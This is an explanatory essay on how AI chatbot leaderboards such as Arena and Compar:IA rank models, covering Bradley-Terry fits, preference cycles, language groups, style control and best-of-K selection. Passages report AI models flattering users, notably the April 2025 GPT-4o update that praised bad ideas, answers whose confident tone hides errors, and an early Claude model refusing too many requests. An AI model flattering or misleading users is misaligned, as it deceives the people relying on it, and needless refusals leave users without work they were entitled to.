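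Each model wins half of its votes overall, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, say 1,000. With 10,000 votes on each pair, the 95% confidence interval is ±3 points. But voters prefer one model two to one in every pair, which corresponds to a gap of 120 points, so the fit is wrong by 120 points about every pair. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that voters see no difference between the models. A million more votes would narrow the interval around 1,000 without correcting the error.

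Anyone who has the votes can detect this problem, but it doesn't show on a leaderboard that prints one score per model. The fit predicts that A will win 50% of its votes against B, but A wins 67%. With 10,000 votes, the gap is about 33 standard errors.

The mix of voters then decides the order. If group 1 grows to 40% of voters and the other two shrink to 30% each, the fitted scores are about 1,023 points for A, 1,000 for B and 977 for C, although the models and the voters' tastes haven't changed. C now ranks last but still beats first-place A in 60% of the votes between them.

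How often this happens with real models is less clear. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank models in random order, the probability of a cycle among them approaches 1 as models are added. With three such voters, a given trio of models has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Arena's 427 models contain 142 non-overlapping trios, so the chance that none of these forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{142}$, or about 0.03%.

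Real voters agree more often than random voters would. Nearly everyone prefers a leading model from 2026 to a small one from 2023, and this removes most of the possible cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting rules to 33,000 early Arena conversations with 20 models, and the resulting rankings mostly matched the Elo ratings. One method found a cycle among lower-ranked models, but with an average of about 170 conversations per pair, chance could have produced it. Cycles are most plausible among models with similar scores, where a modest difference in taste between groups is enough to change the winner.

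### Do language groups disagree?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against a single ranking. They used about 89,000 Arena votes that had a winner and about 19,000 ties, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and 388 more for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. They argue that the apparent random noise in the global ranking comes from mixing groups that agree internally but conflict with each other, and that these groups divide mainly by language.

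Several of the paper's general arguments don't hold up, but some of its examples are striking. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok 4 was third globally but last of 52 among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

A vote for A over B cancels a vote for B over A, and the paper gives the share of decisive votes that cancel as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. Shares this high can arise without opposing groups of voters. If A wins a share $p$ of its votes against B, with $p$ above one half, then a share $2(1-p)$ of the votes cancel, which is 72% at a win rate of 64%. The same share would cancel if every voter had the same 64% chance of picking the better model.

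Moondra and colleagues also describe the top 50 models as "statistically indistinguishable" because the leader would win only 53% of votes against the model in 50th place. They get this figure from a 50-point gap on Arena's website in May 2026. On the standard scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-50/400}} \approx 0.57$$

The paper states the ten-to-one rule, but its conversion table uses the natural exponent $e$ in place of 10. This gives 0.53 for 50 points, and 0.73 for 400 points where the standard scale gives 0.91. The paper's own global fit has much larger gaps than the website did. It puts the first model at 1,144 points and the 50th at 876, so the first should win 82% of votes against the 50th on the standard scale, and 66% even with the paper's conversion.

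Whether two models are statistically distinguishable depends on the number of votes as well as the win rate, so their order can be well established even when voters find them nearly equal. By Lee's formula, about 2,900 direct votes would usually be enough to detect a 53% win rate, and about 500 would usually be enough for 57%.

The evidence about language rests largely on the spread of scores, the highest score in a ranking minus the lowest. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping votes by language increases this spread by "two orders of magnitude", which they take as a sign that people within a language agree. Their global ranking has a spread of 277 points, and a spread a hundred times larger would imply odds of about $10^{69}$ to one in favor of the best model over the worst.

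No group of voters has preferences that strong. The more likely cause is that the paper includes groups with as few as 50 votes, which is very few for ranking 52 models. In a group of that size, the average model appears in about two votes. If all the models were equally good, a quarter of those with two votes would win both and another quarter would lose both, and the fit would push their scores towards infinity in opposite directions. In the paper's example from Italian creative-writing prompts, one voter preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini and another preferred o3 to a model from Amazon. No voter compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the fit ranked all four.

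Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and these had much smaller spreads than the language groups. This is the right kind of check, but it rules out small samples as the cause of the wider spreads only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. The paper also reports that language rankings predict their own group's votes better than the global ranking does. But it tests each ranking on the votes used to fit it, and a ranking with 52 adjustable scores can fit 50 votes almost perfectly.

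*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that language groups differ in their preferences. The researchers held out a fifth of the Arena votes for testing and used the rest to combine models in a way that helped the language group worst served by a single choice. That group's win rate also rose on the held-out votes, which noise in the other votes would not explain. They also looked for pairs of models on which language groups favour different winners. In the five most divided pairs, two groups drawn at random disagreed 42 to 47% of the time, usually with English on one side and languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian on the other. These are the extreme cases, and two evenly matched models would produce about 50% disagreement by chance alone.

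Rankings can differ between languages even when speakers want the same things from an answer. A model that writes clumsy Thai, for example, will lose votes in Thai. Thai readers need a Thai ranking whether the cause is clumsy writing or a difference in taste. But the developer can fix clumsy writing by training the model on better Thai, and any difference in taste would remain.

### Rankings for groups, and for one person

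One remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each group, which works well for groups with many votes. But a language with 1% of the votes gets intervals ten times as wide as those of the full ranking, so its ranking may be too imprecise to use.

A compromise is to fit all the groups together. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking that records voters' age, ethnicity and politics. Its Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each group that the voter belongs to:

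$$\eta = (\theta_i-\theta_j) + \alpha\,(\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for one voter, $\theta$ is a model's baseline, $\Delta u$ is the sum of its adjustments for that voter's groups, and $\alpha$ sets how much the adjustments count. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates the adjustments together and pulls those of small groups towards zero, so a group with only fifty votes can't produce an extreme score. HUMAINE then weights the groups by their share of the census population. This corrects for differences that the site records, though the vaccine surveys showed how much error can remain after such a correction. The same weighting isn't possible with Arena's public votes, where the language of the prompt is the only clue to who the voter is.

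Readers could also set the weights themselves. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which a user picks the topics that matter, decides how much each counts and sees the models reordered. A team building a history tutor, for example, could exclude the software prompts. Ten practitioners tried the interface in interviews, which shows that people can use such a tool but not that it helps them choose better models.

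At its limit, this approach gives every person a separate ranking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports almost no agreement between individual and overall Bradley-Terry rankings for most users, and calls a single leaderboard "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But each person usually casts few votes, and a ranking built from a handful of votes will disagree with the overall one even if that person has average tastes. In the same study, predicting each user's ranking from the topics and style of their prompts reduced the error by only 12% compared with predicting the average ranking for everybody.

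Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much tastes vary across the English-speaking Arena public, simulated 1,000 users whose tastes varied that much and found each one's best model out of ten. For 53% of the simulated users, that model differed from the one that was best for the average user. But a single ranking would have served them almost as well as individual rankings. When every user got their own best model, it won only 55% of comparisons with the model that was best on average, a lead of about 35 rating points. The method may also overestimate how much tastes vary, because it can't separate differences between people from one person's changes of mood.

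### Portfolios and lotteries

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. They say a ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. They conclude that most users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

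This measure is too easy to satisfy. A ranking with huge gaps between its models, combined with the same ranking upside down, covers every vote, even if all the voters chose at random, because one of the two rankings always gives the winning model a probability close to 100%. The search for a portfolio therefore favours rankings with extreme scores, which tend to come from small groups. The five rankings chosen at the 65% threshold came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian specialist knowledge, with none from English prompts.

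The paper builds portfolios of AI models in a similar way, and reports that six well-chosen models cover twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. But each voter saw only two models, so the paper has to use the same group rankings to infer what that voter would think of the other fifty. A small portfolio may still be sensible for a varied public, but showing that it works would require testing it on new votes.

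Maximal lotteries, the method that Khalaf and colleagues build on, have a firmer basis. A lottery gives each model a probability, and a maximal lottery is one that no single model beats on average. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of votes that $i$ wins against $j$ minus the share that it loses. The probabilities $p_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j$$

In the cycle with three equal groups, a maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third. When group 1 grows to 40%, A and C get 40% each and B gets 20%, although Bradley-Terry puts C last. If one model beats every other model head to head, it gets a probability of one. In the earlier example where A beat both B and C but B ranked first because of its large wins over C, a maximal lottery would choose A.

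Copies of a model don't distort a maximal lottery either. Suppose the developer of B adds an exact copy of it to the cycle with equal groups. A now has two opponents that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, so Bradley-Terry moves A into first place and C into last. A maximal lottery splits B's one-third probability between B and the copy and leaves the probabilities of A and C unchanged.

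Khalaf and colleagues found that a maximal lottery based on pooled votes can still neglect a group. On the Arena data, it gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, though voters in some languages liked it much less. Their "robust" version maximises the worst-case win rate across changes in how much each group counts. In its strictest form, it divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, this raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones.

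A lottery doesn't rank the models, and few buyers want to choose one at random. They could instead treat the models with positive probability as a shortlist and test those on their own work. The robust version also requires someone to decide which groups to protect, and it can't protect a group that nobody has recorded.

### Voters became harder to please

Votes can also change because the same people come to judge differently. To measure this, Chen and colleagues tracked votes from month to month on each pair of models that had stayed the same, either because the developer had fixed the version or because anyone could download the finished model.

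The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Among the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise was still 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, difficulty and type of task, and 1.30 points on easy prompts in English, so harder prompts do not seem to account for it. The data contain no prompt text, so a subtler change in what people asked could still have contributed. Turnover among voters explains little of the rise, because the share went up by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same identifier. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones from their first vote.

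The average model on Arena improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that one from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI. Voters may have demanded more from an answer or become better at spotting flaws, but we can't tell which from the votes alone.

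Their choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over those seven and a half months extends at most 1.9 points in either direction. On the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes, and then settled about 5 points below its starting level.

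A simple model from the paper explains the contrast. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality a voter sees in the two answers, and let $r$ be the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter presses "both are bad" when both $q_A$ and $q_B$ are below $r$, so a higher $r$ means more such votes. Which answer is better depends only on whether $q_A$ is above $q_B$, not on $r$.

Comparing models that were never paired directly makes sense only if voters' choices between the same two models stay about the same from month to month. In 2024 they did, at least on average across pairs, which supports the use of relative rankings over time.

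Absolute verdicts from different dates are much less comparable. If developers had tracked the "both are bad" share for their own unchanged models, 17 of the 18 models with enough data would have appeared to get worse. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could make the same correction by keeping a few old, unchanged models in its tests.

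The drift can still affect a relative ranking if the site counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues do in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins 67% of decisive votes throughout, 19% of votes are ordinary ties, and the "both are bad" share rises from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rating gap shrinks from 79 points to 69, although voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed. Leaving "both are bad" votes out of the fit, as Moondra and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

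## Presentation and substance in votes

Voters see the layout of two answers before they read them. One may have headings, bold phrases and a bulleted list, while the other makes the same points in plain paragraphs. If voters tend to pick the formatted one, a model can rise on a leaderboard because of its layout, and a larger or more representative crowd with the same habit would not change that. Researchers have tried to separate presentation from content by looking for visible features that correlate with winning and by altering answers to see how people react.

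### Style control

Statistical adjustment for presentation began with model judges. AlpacaEval has a model judge compare each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the result depended on length. Telling the baseline, a version of GPT-4, to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

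They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

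Arena had a similar puzzle that summer. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked above larger models that most people thought were better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, looked through its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks. Claude also refused rather too many requests. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

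$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ in vote } t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\beta_i-\beta_j+\sum_f \gamma_f z_{ft}\right)}}$$

Here $z_{ft}$ is how much more of feature $f$ model $i$'s answer has than model $j$'s in vote $t$, and $\gamma_f$ is how much each unit of that difference adds to the log-odds of winning. The program fits the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values together. LMSYS used four features: length, headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so that 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 500 counts for much less than 40 against 20. It then rescaled the results so that one unit is one standard deviation.

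Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. On the rating scale, an answer gains 43 points if it is one standard deviation longer and 3 points if it has one standard deviation more bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111, because long answers usually contain more lists.

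Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answer is always one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. With the remaining 27-point lead, A would be expected to win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. The effect of length can't be estimated from the votes between A and B, because A's answer is always longer. The 43-point estimate comes from other votes, in which the same model's answers varied in length.

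When the fit included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place into a tie for first. The adjustment could not correct for Claude's refusals because none of the four features measured refusals.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled version is usually the default, but in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the default for search after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, it added two more terms for the votes it collects by turning one-model chats into comparisons. One corrects for a tendency to pick the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose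 model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Few people would object to correcting for position, since it has no bearing on an answer's quality, but it is harder to say whether formatting does.

### What goes with winning on the French arena

The most detailed study of presentation uses Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a winner, with 116 models in the rankings. They reconstructed what each voter could see when voting. In 11% of cases, the conversation continued after the vote, so the stored answers included text the voter had not yet read.

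They measured five kinds of formatting, the length of each answer, and several properties of its language, including readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. Their main measure of variety is the share of different words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the text. A window with 40 different words scores 0.8. A simpler method divides the number of different words in the whole answer by its total length, but this gives long answers lower scores because any writer repeats more words as a text goes on.

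The table gives the change in the odds of winning when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other. Every column also allows for which models wrote the answers:

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
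| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many headers usually has bold text and lists too, so the estimate for headers alone also includes the effects of bold and lists. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with every measurement available, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop. On those same votes, the estimate for bold was 20.4% before adjusting for length and language.

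The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety held up best across the different fits. In an otherwise even match, the 11% higher odds for bold mean winning 52.6% of votes, or about 18 rating points, and the 16.8% higher odds for variety mean winning 53.9%, or 27 points. The 95% intervals are 8.8% to 13.6% for bold and 14.9% to 18.9% for variety. They come from resampling individual votes, because the data do not identify voters, so they may be too narrow if a few people voted often. Resampling whole weeks gave nearly the same intervals. Vocabulary variety partly reflects content as well as style, since an answer that covers more material needs a wider range of words. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, lowered its estimate only to 13.3%.

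The association between formatting and winning varies by task and subject. Code blocks are associated with winning on programming tasks (+13.1%) and losing on writing tasks (−6.1%), which probably explains why they seem to matter so little overall. The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, from 15% for education to 64% for politics and government, though the figures for the smaller subjects are uncertain. It was also positive for most kinds of task, but not for translation, where bold has little use. Extra length was associated with a much larger increase in the odds of winning when answers were short (+44.6%) than when they were long (+6.3%).

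Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full fit, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 3.1% after two or more. The estimate for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters who have watched a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may rely less on its layout. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may also differ in what people wanted or how good the early answers were.

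Removing all these features from the scores moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, although the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.931 with the raw ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own adjustment for length and formatting by default, and a reader can switch it off. On 27 July 2026, doing so changed some well-known models' ranks dramatically:

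| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

### Does adjustment bring the ranking closer to ability?

Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be better than Mistral Medium will find the adjusted column more believable. But the adjustment moves two Gemini models further from what their benchmark scores suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. Voters ranked the older model ten places higher, and the adjustment widened the gap to fifteen.

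Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. For each benchmark, they matched identical versions of the models and calculated a rank correlation:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
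| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the changes were small and none was statistically clear. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmarks are related and cover many of the same models. The full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations, and by more on average, but none of the seven changes was statistically clear.

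These results do not support the idea that removing formatting reveals a model's ability, at least for the models tested. The comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the most interesting cases, because they had no match in the Epoch index. By contrast, adjusting for formatting raised all four correlations with LMArena's human-vote rankings, by 0.008 to 0.072, but these increases are also within the range of chance.

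A benchmark of difficult science questions is also a poor test of some things that an adjusted ranking might measure better. If the adjustment moved the ranking closer to how useful people find answers after trying them out, the ranking's correlation with benchmark scores need not rise.

### Bias, or part of a good answer?

Few people dispute that longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often on both Arena and Compar:IA, even after allowing for which models wrote them. The case for adjusting rankings to remove the effect of formatting depends on three further claims, all open to question: that the formatting itself wins votes, that it is not part of the quality a ranking should measure, and that a regression can subtract its effect without removing anything else.

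A feature can be associated with winning votes without causing the wins. Suppose that half of all answers are well organised and half are muddled, and that models use bold text in 80% of the organised answers and 20% of the muddled ones. Voters ignore the bold and choose an organised answer over a muddled one 60% of the time. When an answer with bold text meets a plain one, the bold answer is better organised in 64% of cases and worse organised in 4%. It therefore wins 56% of the votes to the plain answer's 44%, even though the bold has no effect on voters.

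Now suppose that voters ignore organisation and choose bold answers 56% of the time simply because they like bold. Bold answers win as often as in the first case, so a regression of votes on bold alone gives the same coefficient in both. Subtracting that coefficient removes a bias in the second case, but in the first it penalises models for being well organised.

Including the models' identities in the fit accounts for some models being better and also using more bold. It does not solve the problem, because a single model may also use more bold in its better-organised answers. LMSYS gave a similar example in 2024: explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

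Zilinskas and colleagues found ambiguous evidence on whether votes reflect presentation or substance. Models that use more formatting have higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60, but this could be because good models structure their answers well or because voters reward structure for its own sake. More votes of the same kind would measure the correlation more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

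Whether votes should reflect formatting depends on what the ranking is meant to measure, since layout can make an answer more helpful but not more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching materials helped people remember and apply the content. The participants were learning from one text, not choosing between two, but the result suggests that formatting can be of real use to readers.

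Subtracting the effect of length can also go wrong. Dubois and colleagues showed this with an artificial attack on their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won 3.7% of the time on the uncorrected benchmark. A simple length correction raised this to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and adjusted the score toward what the model might have achieved at full length. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. No ordinary model behaves like this, but the example shows that a regression can attribute losses to length when the cause is poor quality.

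A correction can also be too large. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that people and model judges may both value a feature, but to different degrees. Suppose headings are worth 20 rating points to human voters and 30 to a judge. The judge overvalues them by 10 points, so the right correction is 10 points. Removing the judge's whole preference for headings would leave it 20 points below the human voters, twice as far from them as before. Finding the right correction requires some human votes for comparison.

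If a model judge is meant to match human preferences, human votes provide a standard for how much to subtract. Dubois and colleagues could check their correction against Arena's ranking, which at the time included any preference its voters had for longer answers. Style control on Arena adjusts the human votes themselves, so collecting more ordinary votes can't show whether it has removed too much.

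Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does. If a model ranks high in both, the measured features don't explain its position. Comparing the two shows that the rank of a model like GPT-5.3 depends on whether the ranking adjusts for presentation, but readers still have to decide which ranking suits their purpose.

### Changing the formatting and nothing else

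An experiment could separate the two explanations. An arena would take finished answers, add or remove bold and headings without changing the words, and randomly assign each voter one version. Because both versions have the same content, any difference in their win rates would have to come from the markup.

In the example with organised and muddled answers, removing the bold would not change the votes if voters care about organisation. If they are drawn to the bold itself, the bold version would win 56% of the time against an unmarked answer of the same quality. By Lee's formula, about 730 votes would usually be enough to tell 56% from 50%. Both explanations may well be partly true, in which case the experiment would show how many of the 42 points come from the markup and how many from the content that usually accompanies it. An arena could also compare short and long conversations. If voters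 judge by layout when they know little about the models, adding bold should change more votes after one exchange than after several.

LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markup. In 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

Showing that bold wins votes would not settle whether it helps readers. Bold might win votes by drawing attention to a warning about drug interactions, which would be useful, or by making a thin answer look authoritative. To distinguish these effects, researchers would also have to test what readers understood or whether they completed a task. Length is harder to study than bold because making an answer longer also changes its content. When Dubois and colleagues told models to write more, the models may have added useful detail as well as padding.

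### Planted errors, confident tones and better charts

Researchers have also experimented with changing the content or tone of answers to see whether people notice. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, first circulated in 2023, had a model write deliberately flawed answers. Some contained factual errors, some were too short, and some had the grammatical mistakes of a language learner. Crowd workers, experts and model judges then compared them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

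The ordering is worrying for anyone who reads a preference ranking as a measure of accuracy, though how worrying depends on the size of the errors. A rater may sensibly prefer a long, useful explanation with a wrong date to one that stops halfway. Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This noticeably improved the model judges' assessments, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' assessments. One likely reason is that people who don't know the right answer won't spot a mistake just because they are asked about accuracy.

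In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. When the researchers compared these marks with their own careful checks, they found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

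A confident tone that hides errors is a more serious problem for arenas than a liking for bold text, because it leads even voters who care only about accuracy to favour the wrong model. Asking a different question on the voting buttons might help if voters noticed errors but forgave them because of a nice layout, but not if they miss the errors.

These experiments used models from 2023, whose mistakes were often easier to find. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers much more complex work, in an arena where AI agents analyse a user's own data and write a report, typically with about ten figures. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. When users gave reasons for a vote, they named completeness 61% of the time and accuracy 48% of the time.

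Reports with more figures and tables won more often, after controlling for the models, the running time and the other measured features. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures was associated with 68% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in tables with 58% higher odds. Word count was associated with 28% higher odds by itself, but in the joint fit its estimate fell below zero, with an interval wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Figures in a data analysis are partly content, since a chart of a model's prediction errors, for example, may be the best evidence in the report.

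Sun and colleagues also had three model judges assess 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 68 to 78% of cases.

This comparison comes closest to directly testing appearance against correctness in recent votes, but it is weak evidence. With 37 cases, the interval around the users' 40.5% runs from about 26% to 57%, so users may have had no preference either way. The judges themselves decided which reports were more correct, so it is unsurprising that they tended to choose those reports, and nobody independently checked whether they were right. The 500 pairs may also be unrepresentative, since users chose the report with more figures in 70% of them but in only 57% of the full set of votes.

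### Flattery

An answer can also win votes by pleasing the person who asked. By 2025, models on Arena had become more emotional in tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended style control with a count of emoji and a five-point rating of each answer's sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warned that positive answers might also be better ones. The same problem arises with length and formatting.

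The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model came in the same month. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

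OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May. Developers train such models partly by rewarding answers that score well on certain signals, and the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

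OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead because of the user results.

A thumbs-up differs from an arena vote because the user rates one answer without seeing another. An arena voter who sees honest criticism next to empty praise may recognise that the praise is empty. The update also combined several changes, so it is not possible to tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. However, favourable reactions from users in a short trial did not reveal a fault that became obvious within days of wider use. Arena votes are also quick reactions, usually after a single exchange.

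Style control offers little protection against flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that will clearly lose money. Model A calls it brilliant, and model B explains the problem in an equally long answer with the same formatting. If the user votes for A, every style difference in the formula is zero, so the whole win goes into A's score. Adjusting for the sentiment rating would offset some of this, because A's answer is more positive. But the adjustment would be the same if the plan were excellent and the praise deserved, so someone has to judge the plan to tell the two cases apart.

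## When developers aim at the ranking

Before releasing a model, developers can train it to write the kind of answer that wins votes. They can also build dozens of versions, let Arena's visitors vote on each under a codename, and publish only the version with the highest score. Choosing a winner this way raises the published score partly through luck and partly because the chosen version suits these particular voters.

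### Luck among equal versions

Suppose a developer tests $K$ equally good versions of a model, each with the true score $\beta$. The votes give version $k$ the estimate $\hat\beta_k=\beta+s\,\varepsilon_k$, where $s$ is the standard error and $\varepsilon_k$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. All $K$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$. The derivative of this expression is the probability density of the highest draw, so the highest draw averages

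$$m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For ten versions, $m_K$ is 1.54. A developer who publishes the best of ten equal versions therefore gets a score that is about one and a half standard errors too high on average.

After $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt n$ rating points, which gives these average boosts:

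| Versions tested | $m_K$ | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 30,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 5 points |

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes. Near the top of Arena's text ranking, gaining 17 points by chance could move a model up several places.

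The winner's 95% confidence interval is also misleading. It contains the true score only if the highest of the $K$ estimates is within 1.96 standard errors of that score. The probability of this is about $0.975^K$, or 78% for ten versions and 28% for fifty. Collecting more votes during the test doesn't raise these probabilities, because the interval and the boost shrink at the same rate.

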